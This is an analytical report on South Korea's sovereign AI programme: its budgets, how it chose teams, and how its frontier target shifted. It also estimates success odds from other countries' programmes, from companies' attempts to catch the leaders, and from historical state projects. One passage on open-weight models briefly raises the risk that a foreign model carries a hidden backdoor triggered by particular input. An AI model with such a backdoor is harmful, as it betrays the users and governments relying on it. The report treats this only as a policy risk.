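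Companies would have to add their own money. Ryu describes private investment matching the government's, for a total of about 9.4 trillion won. At a parliamentary audit in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the private share at 11 trillion won and the total at 16 trillion, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The larger total fits one proposal the ministry has discussed, for a new company 30% owned by the state. Even 16 trillion won is about $12 billion, less than the $13–25 billion that a leading laboratory probably spends on research computing in a year.

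The programme has the most stages where it spends the least money. By February 2027 the government will have spent a little over 320 billion won on three rounds of competition, about 7% of the 4.7 trillion won frontier budget. That would be a good price for learning which team deserves the larger sum. But the larger sum appears in a single year's budget, with no published test between the first chips and the last.

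The link between the competition and the frontier attempt has also weakened. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the audit that the original idea was for the two finalists to build the frontier model. This would have raised their allocation from about 1,000 chips each to more than 10,000, so the ministry feared accusations of favouritism. It decided to hold a separate tender and buy shares instead of giving grants. The finalists can apply and may receive some preference, but winning the competition no longer guarantees a place in the next stage.

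### The argument over elimination

Critics say the competition is slow and spreads resources thinly. Choosing two teams will have taken about 20 months, in a field that Bae says changes every three to six months. When Ryu asked companies and experts whether more chips for each competitor would close the gap with the frontier, they agreed that South Korea would have to concentrate its resources, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Ryu acknowledges that elimination created a stigma for the losers, but calls the risk unavoidable when resources were short, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

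The case for several teams is strongest at the base-model stage. Suppose five teams each have an independent 20% chance of building a good model. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single team with everyone's chips would need a 67% chance to do as well, and the extra chips may not raise its odds that far. At the frontier, a single team can be the better choice. If an attempt needs at least 10,000 chips to have any chance, dividing 10,000 chips among five teams leaves none of them able to succeed.

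Motif's record supports starting with several teams. The government did not pick Motif in 2025, but within six months of joining, the company had built the model with the highest index score. If the ministry had concentrated its money on one of its first choices, it would not have funded that model. This suggests that officials were poor at predicting which team would do best, though one example can't show that competition works better in general. An industry official quoted by Nam also credits the project with expanding the pool of talent.

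Elimination and concentration are compatible if the government uses elimination to decide where to concentrate. The timetable makes this awkward because the ministry planned to open the frontier tender in December, before the last evaluation ends. One of the project's expert evaluators told ZDNet Korea that this would confuse the companies. Opening the tender early does little harm if the ministry waits for the evaluation to end before choosing a winner, as it says it will.

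Running both programmes at once may be harder to justify. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that companies and public bodies would prefer a frontier model to the national foundation model if both existed. A tree that counted the full value of both would therefore count some of the same users twice. Bae answers that much of industry needs cheaper, faster or more specialised models. This is plausible, but an analyst would still have to estimate how many users would stay with the smaller model.

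### How the target moved

In July 2026 Bae said support on the existing scale could not produce a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. By October Ryu had stopped using the 95% target for the frontier attempt, calling it vague, and was discussing a replacement with experts. Ryu considered it unrealistic to equal the richest American companies, but thought about 5 trillion won of public money, matched by private money, could produce a model close to the best Chinese ones.

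Accounts differ even on this target. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, describes the aim as surpassing the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Beating those models is less likely than coming close to them, and Chinese developers will have released new ones before the programme finishes.

The new target is also a poor fit for one of the programme's stated purposes. Bae told the Assembly that South Korea needs a frontier model partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models in the British and American software-exploitation tests in July. A Korean model at that level could meet the target but be of limited use against those threats.

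The ministry's critics disagree about how much of this was foreseeable. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, pointed out that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy". Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University noted that the first project was meant to produce a frontier model by the standards of its time, and wants the government to state clearly what the new one should achieve and by when.

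For the third evaluation, the ministry plans to adjust its criteria with the teams as the technology changes. This makes sense if the goal is to keep up with the leaders, but it makes results harder to compare between rounds, and the government could lower the standard to suit the teams it has. An analyst could guard against this by recording, before each round, the score at which the government would stop.

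### The dates, and the budget vote

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | First evaluation cuts five teams to three; Motif joins in February |
| 18 August 2026 | Second evaluation cuts four teams to three |
| 2 December 2026 | National Assembly passes the 2027 budget |
| December 2026 | Frontier tender opens (planned) |
| Mid-February 2027 | Third evaluation chooses two finalists (planned) |
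| February 2027 at the earliest | Ministry chooses where to invest the frontier money (planned) |
| March 2027 | Frontier programme begins (planned) |
| 2 December 2027 | Legal deadline for the 2028 budget |

These dates can slip. The ministry originally planned to choose the finalists by the end of 2026. The state-owned Korea Development Bank also has to review the frontier investment, and Ryu expects the review to take considerable time.

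The yearly budget vote is the clearest point at which someone outside the ministry can stop the programme. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, but trimmed the new Future Fund, the source of the programme's frontier AI money. The government will put extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom into the fund. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reports that the parties cut the fund's planned spending by 14%, from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

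It is unclear whether the frontier programme kept its full 4.7 trillion won. If every project in the fund lost the same share, the programme would have about 4 trillion won left, and the loss would equal the budgeted price of some 1,700 Rubin chips. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) reports that the final research budget fell by only about 75 billion won from the government's proposal, but this does not settle the question. The entire AI share of that budget is 4 trillion won, so at least part of the programme's original 4.7 trillion must lie outside it.

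The vote does not fix the amount for the year either. Under the agreement described in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the government may adjust the fund's spending by up to 20% without asking the Assembly again. The government had wanted 30%. Ministers may therefore be able to restore some of the frontier money, or move some of it elsewhere, before the next vote.

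## Track records of AI entrants and earlier state programmes

South Korea's programme provides data on costs and dates, but one unfinished case is not enough to estimate a success rate. Evidence on success has to come from other countries' AI programmes, companies that tried to catch up with the leading laboratories, and older state projects that ran in stages.

### National AI programmes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a list of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires each project to have a stated national aim, a real contribution of money or resources, and an official document behind it, such as a law or a contract. A press release about a partnership does not qualify. Where the budget is public, the government must put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000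 for a model or dataset.

The table below uses that rule with two changes. A country must have projects on both models and chips, and its row gives the best-scoring model from any developer based there, even if private investors paid for it. A stage counts as reached only when its product exists. Scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* for France. The table omits South Korea, which would also qualify and whose best model on the leaderboard scores 14.

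| Country or bloc | Stage reached | Public money | Best listed model | Score (leader: 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Base model | Mistral is mostly privately funded | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | Base model | About $148 billion of AI investment of all kinds | K2 Horizon | 18 |
| Canada | Base model | C$2 billion for computing, up to C$240 million for Cohere | Command A+ | 6 |
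| India | Base model | $1.25 billion | Sarvam 105B | No score |
| Switzerland | Base model | More than 10 million chip-hours | Apertus 70B | No score |
| Japan | Base model | One of the two largest disclosed totals | None | No score |
| European Union | Compute | €20 billion for "AI Factories" | None | No score |
| United Kingdom | Compute | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | None | No score |

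Six of the eight entrants have a base model, and none is near the frontier. Mistral, the highest scorer, depends least on the state. Artificial Analysis does not test every model, so a missing score does not mean a score of zero. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the leaders in hacking ability more closely and sooner than Western intelligence agencies expected. If the agencies are right, Japan's position is stronger than its blank row suggests.

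The spending figures are the least reliable part of the table. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of all disclosed spending to the Emirates and Japan, but says that the totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. One entry is a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi with just over 4,000 Blackwell chips. At the price South Korea paid, those chips would cost about $500 million, so most of the budget must be for something else.

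National AI budgets also cover much besides models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) found that Brazil had committed $4.2 billion to AI, of which $200 million, or about 5%, was for a national language model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion through its state company HUMAIN. Yet its ALLaM model is an adaptation of Meta's Llama, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026). Dividing results by headline budgets is therefore a poor way to estimate what the money buys.

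Switzerland is the exception because it contributed computing time. The 10 million chip-hours that Tech Policy Press reports for Apertus would cost about $20 million at $2 an hour, compared with the $12 million estimated earlier for the final run of the larger model. The higher figure could include the smaller version and trial runs, or the chips could have run less efficiently than the estimate assumed.

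Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, released the Emirates' K2 Horizon in September with up to 375 billion parameters. The model scores 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* and 18 on the current leaderboard. Apparently the tests got harder while the model stayed the same, so the lower score does not show that the programme has gone backwards.

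### Companies that tried to catch up

Companies are a better test of the frontier stage because many of them set out to match the leaders. This count covers ten developers, other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that trained a general language model from scratch and presented themselves as competitors to the best. A company "reached parity" if one of its models ranked first on a broad independent index, and "held" parity if the company was still level with the leaders a year later.

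The lags given in months below are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A company's lag is the time since the trend line of the best models passed the company's score. The June 2026 figures are from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copied Artificial Analysis' scores when the leader had 61.4.

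| Company | Closest approach | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | First on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2025 | Twelfth in June 2026, with 53.2 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months behind, January 2025 | Thirteenth in June 2026, with 51.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Third on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 46 against 65 now |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months behind, July 2025 | 43 against 65 now |
| Mistral | 4.6 months behind, July 2024 | 17.8 months behind in February 2026 |
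| Meta | 5.0 months behind, July 2024 | 19.5 months behind in February 2026; 50 against 65 now |
| MiniMax | Eighth in June 2026, with 54.7 | 29 against 65 now |
| Inflection | Announced a model close to GPT-4, March 2024 | Lost most of its staff the same month |
| Cohere | No close approach on these measures | 6 against 65 now |
| Aleph Alpha | No close approach on these measures | Stopped building general models |

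Only xAI reached parity, which it then lost. Its Grok 4 model took first place about two years after the company was announced, and OpenAI's GPT-5 displaced it the following month. xAI had built one of the world's largest computing clusters to get there. Its newer cluster has about 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 each.

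Money alone has not kept Meta at the frontier. Meta has far more of it than any programme in the national table, yet its lag behind the frontier grew from five months to more than nineteen before its newer Muse models narrowed the gap. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in a single round, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its employees, and its attempt to build frontier models ended. In the tree, Inflection passed the first three stages and then lost the staff it had gained in the talent stage. Germany's Aleph Alpha moved into consulting because it could not keep up, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

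Other measures would change the number of successes. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. DeepSeek does not count as a success on that comparison. The trend-line measure puts DeepSeek within two months of the frontier in January 2025, so it would count as a second success under a looser definition of parity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes performance as converging at the frontier, and its March 2026 scores from user votes put xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier. However, users who compare two answers to an everyday question may not notice differences that show up in long technical tasks.

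A twelve-month lag is a much easier target. At least five of the ten companies came within five months of the trend line at some point. Staying close to it was harder, as Mistral and Meta found, because a developer falls another month behind for each month it goes without a release.

### From a count to a probability

A count of zero successes does not mean that success is impossible. The simplest way to turn a small count into odds is to begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then update on the cases. After s successes in n attempts, the mean estimate is

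(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data. With 0 successes in 12 attempts, the posterior mean of the success rate is 1/14, or about 7%.

The same method gives an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so high rates become less plausible with each failure. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the true rate is above some value u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives

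u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

For twelve failures, u is about 21%. An analyst can be 95% confident that the success rate is lower than that if the prior is reasonable and the cases are independent and alike.

The real counts give a range of answers:

| Reference class | Successes | Mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0 of 12 | 7% | 21% |
| National models trained from scratch, reaching parity | 0 of 21 | 4% | 13% |
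| Ten companies, reaching parity | 1 of 10 | 17% | 36% |
| Ten companies, holding parity for a year | 0 of 10 | 8% | 24% |

CNAS counted 21 national models as of June 2026. All of them "lag far behind the frontier", according to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

The test of whether to continue can use these results directly. In the two-stage example, the break-even probability of the main attempt was one third. Given 0 successes in 12, the probability that the true success rate is at least that high is (2/3)¹³, or about 0.5%. Given the companies' 1 success in 10, it is about 8%. A government with a break-even probability of 10% could not decide from either record, because even 0 in 12 leaves a 25% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

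At the base-model stage, by contrast, all six countries in the table that trained such a model from scratch produced one, which gives a mean of 7/8, or 88%, and a 95% lower bound of about 65%. But that count is partly circular, because a training run that failed and never led to a release is unlikely to be listed. The standard for success is also low, since a model with a score of 6 counts as much as one with 26.

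A low score on a general index hardly matters for some purposes. Bondarenko and colleagues report that Bulgaria's BgGPT beat some popular foreign models on Bulgarian school exams, and CNAS describes a version of Apertus that a Swiss canton uses to translate confidential documents. If the goal is a model that does a national task well, some of the 21 failures count as successes.

The choice of prior also matters when there are so few cases. A uniform prior has a mean of 50%, which is generous for the chance of matching the world's richest laboratories. With a prior mean of 10% given the weight of ten past cases, 0 successes in 12 would lower the estimate to 1/22, or under 5%. The two priors would give nearly the same answer with several hundred cases, but there will not be that many frontier attempts to count.

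### How far the count can be trusted

The list of companies omits Anthropic, the most successful entrant, only because it became one of the leaders that others try to catch. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and an analyst drawing up the list that year would have counted it as a challenger. Including it makes the count 2 in 11 for reaching parity and 1 in 11 for holding it, and raises the means to 23% and 15%.

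Selection can also make the success rate look too high, because companies that gave up early leave little trace and CNAS excludes projects for which it has only weak evidence. If ten more companies had tried and failed unnoticed, the original 1 in 10 would become 1 in 20, with a mean of 9%.

How cases are coded can matter as much as which cases are missing. Epoch AI's data list the United Kingdom as a home country of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Classifying laboratories by location would therefore count Britain as having reached the frontier. Control is the better criterion for a programme whose purpose is independence, and by that criterion Britain has no such success, because an American company owns the laboratory and the American government could restrict its exports.

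A more serious difficulty is that hardly any national programme has tried to reach the frontier. Chatham House says that only the United States and China seek to dominate it, although Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as pursuing from-scratch models aimed at it. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models on CNAS's list have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. These smaller models are not failed attempts to reach the frontier, because their developers chose to build small models.

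If only the seven or so larger models count as attempts, the record is 0 in 7, with a mean of 11% and an upper bound of 31%. If none counts, the record is 0 in 0, and the formula gives a mean of 50%, which comes entirely from the prior. The national record therefore does not show whether the task is nearly impossible for a middle power or whether no middle power has seriously attempted it.

The cases are also not independent. Most national teams buy Nvidia chips, read the same published papers and lack the same unpublished methods. If one of these shared conditions makes success impossible, 21 failures are little more informative than one. A standard correction replaces n with n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between any two outcomes. If r is 0.3, the 21 projects are as informative as 3 independent ones, which raises the mean from 4% to 20% and the upper bound from 13% to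 53%. Nobody has measured r, and there are too few successes to measure it, so the 13% bound implies much more certainty than the data support.

Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but the estimate less precise. An analyst might include only companies whose founders came from Google, OpenAI or Meta, since a coalition that recruited top people would resemble them. Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Mistral and Cohere qualify, and two of the five reached parity. The mean estimate of the success rate is then 43%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 15% and 73%, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. The result is consistent with the view that experienced people matter a great deal, but founders of this kind also attract more money, and five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

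The frontier also moved more slowly during past attempts. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September. At that rate, a developer 19.5 months behind, as Meta was in February 2026, trails by about 23 points. To catch up in two years, it would have to gain those 23 points plus the 28 that the leaders would add in that time, which means improving about 80% faster than they do.

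Followers have become more competitive, however. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of only four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. That is equivalent to 24 points a year, which suggests either that the frontier has sped up again or that the two averages do not match exactly. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the field is moving fast. The recent record supports giving much better odds in the tree to staying within a year of the leaders than to matching them. Most of the developers that have stayed within a year are Chinese companies with large teams, not governments starting from nothing.

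### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Older state programmes are easier to assess because they have ended. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build machines that would reason with stored knowledge, using many processors at once and running programs written as logical statements. A new institute, ICOT, carried out the work with researchers on loan from Japanese electronics companies.

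The project had three phases. The institute spent the first three years on basic components and programming tools, the next four on subsystems, and the last phase on a complete prototype. The government continued funding the project after each phase and by 1992 had spent more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at the exchange rate of the time.

By then ICOT had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and an operating system and a programming language for them. It had met much of its technical specification. But ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy a specialised machine, and logic programming had not led to the practical reasoning systems the ministry had hoped for. Companies did not turn the prototypes into a successful product line.

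An analyst could therefore code the project as a success if the goal was the machine described in the plan, or as a failure if the goal was world leadership in intelligent computers, even though no phase failed. On the first reading, all three phases succeeded and the formula would give a mean of 80%, but that figure would be useless for predicting whether a national AI programme will produce a valuable model.

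The project's reviewers checked whether the work was progressing, but it mattered more whether the finished machine would still be worth having. That value enters the recursion through V(i+1), which a government has to estimate again at each review because a base model can meet every target in its contract and still be worth less than a free model that someone else released a month earlier.

The programme's fallback value held up better than its machines, because the researchers returned to their companies with experience of parallel computing and ICOT released its software free of charge. A similar arrangement would preserve more of an AI team's fallback value but make the team harder to keep together for the frontier attempt.

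Other countries' responses to Japan's programme could enlarge the reference class. The American military's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million for five years. Both trained people and produced useful research, but neither achieved the broad machine intelligence or industrial leadership its supporters had promised. However, they are poor independent evidence because both were reactions to Japan and relied on much the same ideas about how to program intelligence.

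### Nuclear programmes, stage by stage

The best stage data for a national technology race come from nuclear weapons programmes. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and placed each in one of four states: no interest, exploration, pursuit or acquisition. A country that only studied the option counted as exploring. Pursuit required more, such as a cabinet-level decision to build weapons or the development of technology that had no other use.

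The AI data do not distinguish between exploring and attempting in this way. An equivalent rule might count a frontier attempt only if a cabinet had approved it and paid for a large enough cluster. Most of the 21 national models would then count as exploration rather than as failed attempts.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), a later dataset, finds that 31 countries explored nuclear weapons, 17 of them launched a weapons programme, and 10 of those 17 acquired weapons. The conditional rates are 55% (17/31) from exploration to pursuit and 59% (10/17) from pursuit to acquisition. As with the Swiss start-up's milestones, a tree needs these separate rates rather than their product (32%).

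The first rate mostly measures choices. A country that explored and stopped usually decided that it did not need the weapon or could not accept the consequences, so the 55% belongs at a decision point rather than on a chance branch. Politics also affects the second rate, because South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes largely under American pressure. Excluding them raises the rate from 10 in 17 to 10 in 15, or 67%, which is closer to the odds of technical success. Excluding every country that stopped for political reasons would overcorrect, because leaders find it easier to abandon a programme that is going badly.

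Singh and Way also found that proliferation was associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak integration into the world economy. A similar analysis of AI programmes would let the odds vary with a country's talent, chips and alliances, but it would be guesswork today because there are only one or two successes to explain.

An average success rate can also hide a trend. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, and ten that started later, only three of which had succeeded. The successful early projects took about seven years on average, and the successful later ones about seventeen. The later programmes did worse despite having more published science to draw on, which Hymans blames on leaders who interfered with their scientists and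 undermined professional standards. A forecast made in 1970 from the record to that date would have greatly overestimated the success rate of later programmes.

Hymans's explanation applies to AI because a minister can promise a date or choose a team for political reasons. It also limits how much a newcomer can expect published methods to help. Export controls became stricter in the same period and may explain some of the decline. Controls on chips are their counterpart in AI.

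The numerical rates from nuclear weapons programmes should not go into an AI tree. Physics determines what a fission weapon has to do, so a design that worked in 1945 would still work today. A state that acquires a weapon keeps it even if its rivals build better ones. A frontier model has no fixed specification, and xAI lost first place within weeks. The nuclear record is a closer match for a government that wants a model of fixed ability, because that government too can take as long as it needs and stop when the model works.

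### Timing a project task by task

Success rates don't show how long a programme will take or what it will cost. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown et al., 2006) addresses both questions with standard methods from industrial project management. It divides the project into tasks, estimates the time, money and other resources each needs, and records which tasks must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, determines the earliest completion date. The technique needs no record of past successes, so it works even for a project with no close precedent.

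A small invented schedule shows how it would work for the first three stages of an AI programme:

| Task | Months | Cannot start before |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit a core team | 6 | |
| Write and test training software | 9 | Recruitment ends |
| Prepare a site and connect power | 24 | |
| Order and receive chips | 12 | |
| Install the chips | 3 | Site and chips are ready |
| Train the base model | 6 | Chips and software are ready |

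The longest chain is the site, installation and training, which takes 24 + 3 + 6 = 33 months. The chains that start with recruitment and with the chip order each take 21 months, so hiring faster would not bring the model forward. The government can order the chips up to a year after it starts on the site without delaying the model, and will probably get newer ones. Alternatively, the team can spend that year proving itself on rented chips.

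The method also helps an analyst decide where extra money is worth spending. If the government pays to finish the site six months sooner, the model will arrive after 27 months. If it cuts a year from the site, all three chains take 21 months, and any further gain requires speeding up all of them. The cost of saving a month therefore rises as the schedule gets shorter. The analyst can compare that cost with the value of having the model a month earlier, and the government can stop paying where the two are equal.

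In its basic form, the method assumes that every task will eventually succeed and that its duration is known. Both assumptions make the schedule too optimistic. If a training run has a 70% chance of working and the team repeats it until it does, it will need 1.43 runs on average, and the expected total rises from 33 months to about 35.6. Uncertain durations add a less obvious delay when tasks run in parallel. If the site and the chips are each equally likely to take 18 or 30 months, independently of each other, each takes 24 months on average, but installation has to wait for the later of the two, which takes 27 months on average.

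Delay mainly makes a weapon more expensive, but it also raises the standard a frontier model has to meet. If the best models keep gaining 14 ECI points a year, they will score about 39 points higher after 33 months, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Each further month adds more than a point. An analyst therefore has to estimate the schedule and the odds of parity together.

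## Expert judgement on reaching the frontier and on second place

Past attempts suggest average odds of reaching the frontier of between 4% and 43%, depending on which cases an analyst counts. A government therefore has to rely partly on expert judgement. Nearly all the experts think that a middle power acting alone would fail, but they disagree about whether a group of countries could succeed and about what a country would gain by coming second.

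### Could a coalition reach the frontier?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are the most confident that the frontier can be reached. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo with 29 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, they write that a partnership of mid-sized countries can feasibly produce frontier models, though such countries probably face insurmountable barriers on their own.

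Their main argument is that ten countries can share a single bill for research and training, because that cost does not rise with the number of users. The cost of serving users does rise, so each country can pay for its own. They projected costs that a group of rich countries could afford: $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028 for the most expensive training run, and $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in the same years for the most expensive cluster.

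Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would cost closer to $100 million than $1.1 billion. But a training run or a cluster is only one purchase, and a leading laboratory probably spends $13–25 billion a year on research computing. European funding has also been slow. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If a big data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, those chips will not be running before 2028.

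Their argument about talent is weaker. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that a partnership could persuade many of them to return. But the count includes people who have built their careers at American companies. Citations also measure published work, and a frontier attempt depends heavily on unpublished methods.

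Leicht's case against a single country trying to reach the frontier alone also starts from costs. The most ambitious middle-power projects promise to match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier, and American capacity keeps growing. Leicht also doubts that a new method would let a country avoid the expense, because the search for new methods benefits from scale and the leading laboratories have found several while keeping their lead. Abecassis and colleagues want to bet on such advances, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier with less money, although Mistral has since fallen much further behind.

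Leicht is more hopeful about a coalition with about $500 billion. Within months of switching on its first clusters, it might have a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier, and if things go well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. This is a bold forecast, since only about half of the ten companies counted earlier ever came within five months of the leaders. The forecast depends on the coalition recruiting people who already know the leaders' methods.

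Leicht nevertheless expects that no such coalition will form, because governments will not stake their finances on what they still see as a speculative technical bet. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unreliable members because they depend on the United States for security. A decision tree should keep these political judgements separate from the technical odds. If a coalition has a 5% chance of forming and holding together, and a 40% chance of success if it does, the overall chance of success today is 2%. A government whose partners have already paid should use 40%.

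Brookings, a Washington think tank, also sees politics as the main obstacle. It estimates that even a middle-power effort focused on robots and industry would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could supply tens of billions. The European Union could afford to borrow more, but changes to its long-term budget require unanimity. American pressure is another risk. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group that the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined. The letter would bar members from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

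*Against Comparative Advantage* argues from the precedent of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel, where it saw no natural strength for the country. South Korea had no iron ore of its own and a small home market, and a neighbouring country had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank refused to lend to the new steelmaker, POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and by 1985 it had lower costs than its Japanese rival. The paper concludes that a state can create strengths it does not start with, and that experts who look only at existing strengths will miss this.

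POSCO's success is weak evidence about the odds, because it was chosen for having succeeded and other state-backed industries failed. The standard a steelmaker has to reach also changes more slowly than the AI frontier. A mill that takes twelve years to become efficient can sell its steel in the meantime, whereas a model that takes twelve years to match today's best will be worthless. The essay does not use POSCO to argue for parity, and it advises that national models should not compete at the frontier. The precedent therefore supports better odds for a base model or a follower than for a frontier attempt.

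### What second place is worth

Leicht argues that a follower model is not worth a large national effort, whether or not the United States keeps the best models for itself. If it does, and those models determine the outcome of economic and military contests, a follower is too weak to help. It is also harder to build, because its developers can no longer study the leading models or train on their outputs. If access stays open, a country can import better models for less money.

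The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. The United States might cut off access briefly, as it did in June 2026, or cut off only the newest models. Many tasks do not need the best model anyway. Leicht accepts some of this, and elsewhere suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback. The disagreement is mostly about how much to pay.

A simple formula separates the points in dispute. Let q be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss a national follower would prevent, and o the share that a freely downloadable model would prevent anyway. The follower's value as insurance is then

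q × L × (s − o)

The table uses invented figures, with a 10% chance of a cut-off that would cost $50 billion.

| Kind of work | Follower prevents | Downloadable model prevents | Follower's value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best model will do | 10% | 5% | $0.25 billion |
| Routine work, any model allowed | 80% | 70% | $0.5 billion |
| Sensitive work, foreign models barred | 80% | 0% | $4 billion |

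Leicht is thinking of the first row, and supporters of national models are thinking of the last. The middle row shows how much open-weight models matter. In that case, a follower can be very useful and still add little, because the country could have had nearly the same protection for the price of running an open-weight model on its own chips. Brookings similarly says that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

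*Against Comparative Advantage* gives reasons not to rely on openly released models. Their developers may stop releasing them, as Meta did when it kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly for safety reasons. Companies also want to earn back the billions they spend on a model, which gives them another reason to stop. A Chinese model might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. Abecassis and colleagues add that some licences restrict use, and that Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications. They also expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as models become more dangerous.

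Developers have not stopped releasing open-weight models, and since January 2026 the best ones have been only about four months behind the frontier on average. If releases did stop, a country would keep the models it had already downloaded, so its protection would fade over a year or two instead of vanishing at once. If it had kept a capable team, it could use that time to train its own model. For a country that trusts foreign open-weight models, keeping the team may therefore be cheaper insurance than training a new follower model every year. The risk of a backdoor is a better reason to train from scratch, because adapting a foreign model may not remove the backdoor.

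The need for a model that suits local language and data is a weaker reason to pursue the frontier, since a country can usually adapt an open-weight model. In the Tony Blair Institute paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) recommend small adapted models and enough domestic computing to keep critical services running. They think most countries neither can nor need to replicate frontier-scale capability.

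A follower model can also give a country bargaining power even if few people use it. A country that spends $10 billion a year on foreign AI would save $500 million if having a credible alternative got it a 5% discount. But its suppliers already compete with open-weight models, so the national model adds bargaining power only where the country could not use those. Leicht warns that governments tend to protect their champions by pushing ministries and companies to use them, and the resulting loss of productivity could easily exceed the discount.

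The cost of staying in second place may rise quickly. Leicht argues that a follower's losses will grow if following costs a stable share of what the leaders spend and most revenue goes to the leaders. At 5% of a $20 billion research budget, following would cost $1 billion a year today. If the leaders' budgets grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3 a year, it would cost $3–9 billion a year two years from now.

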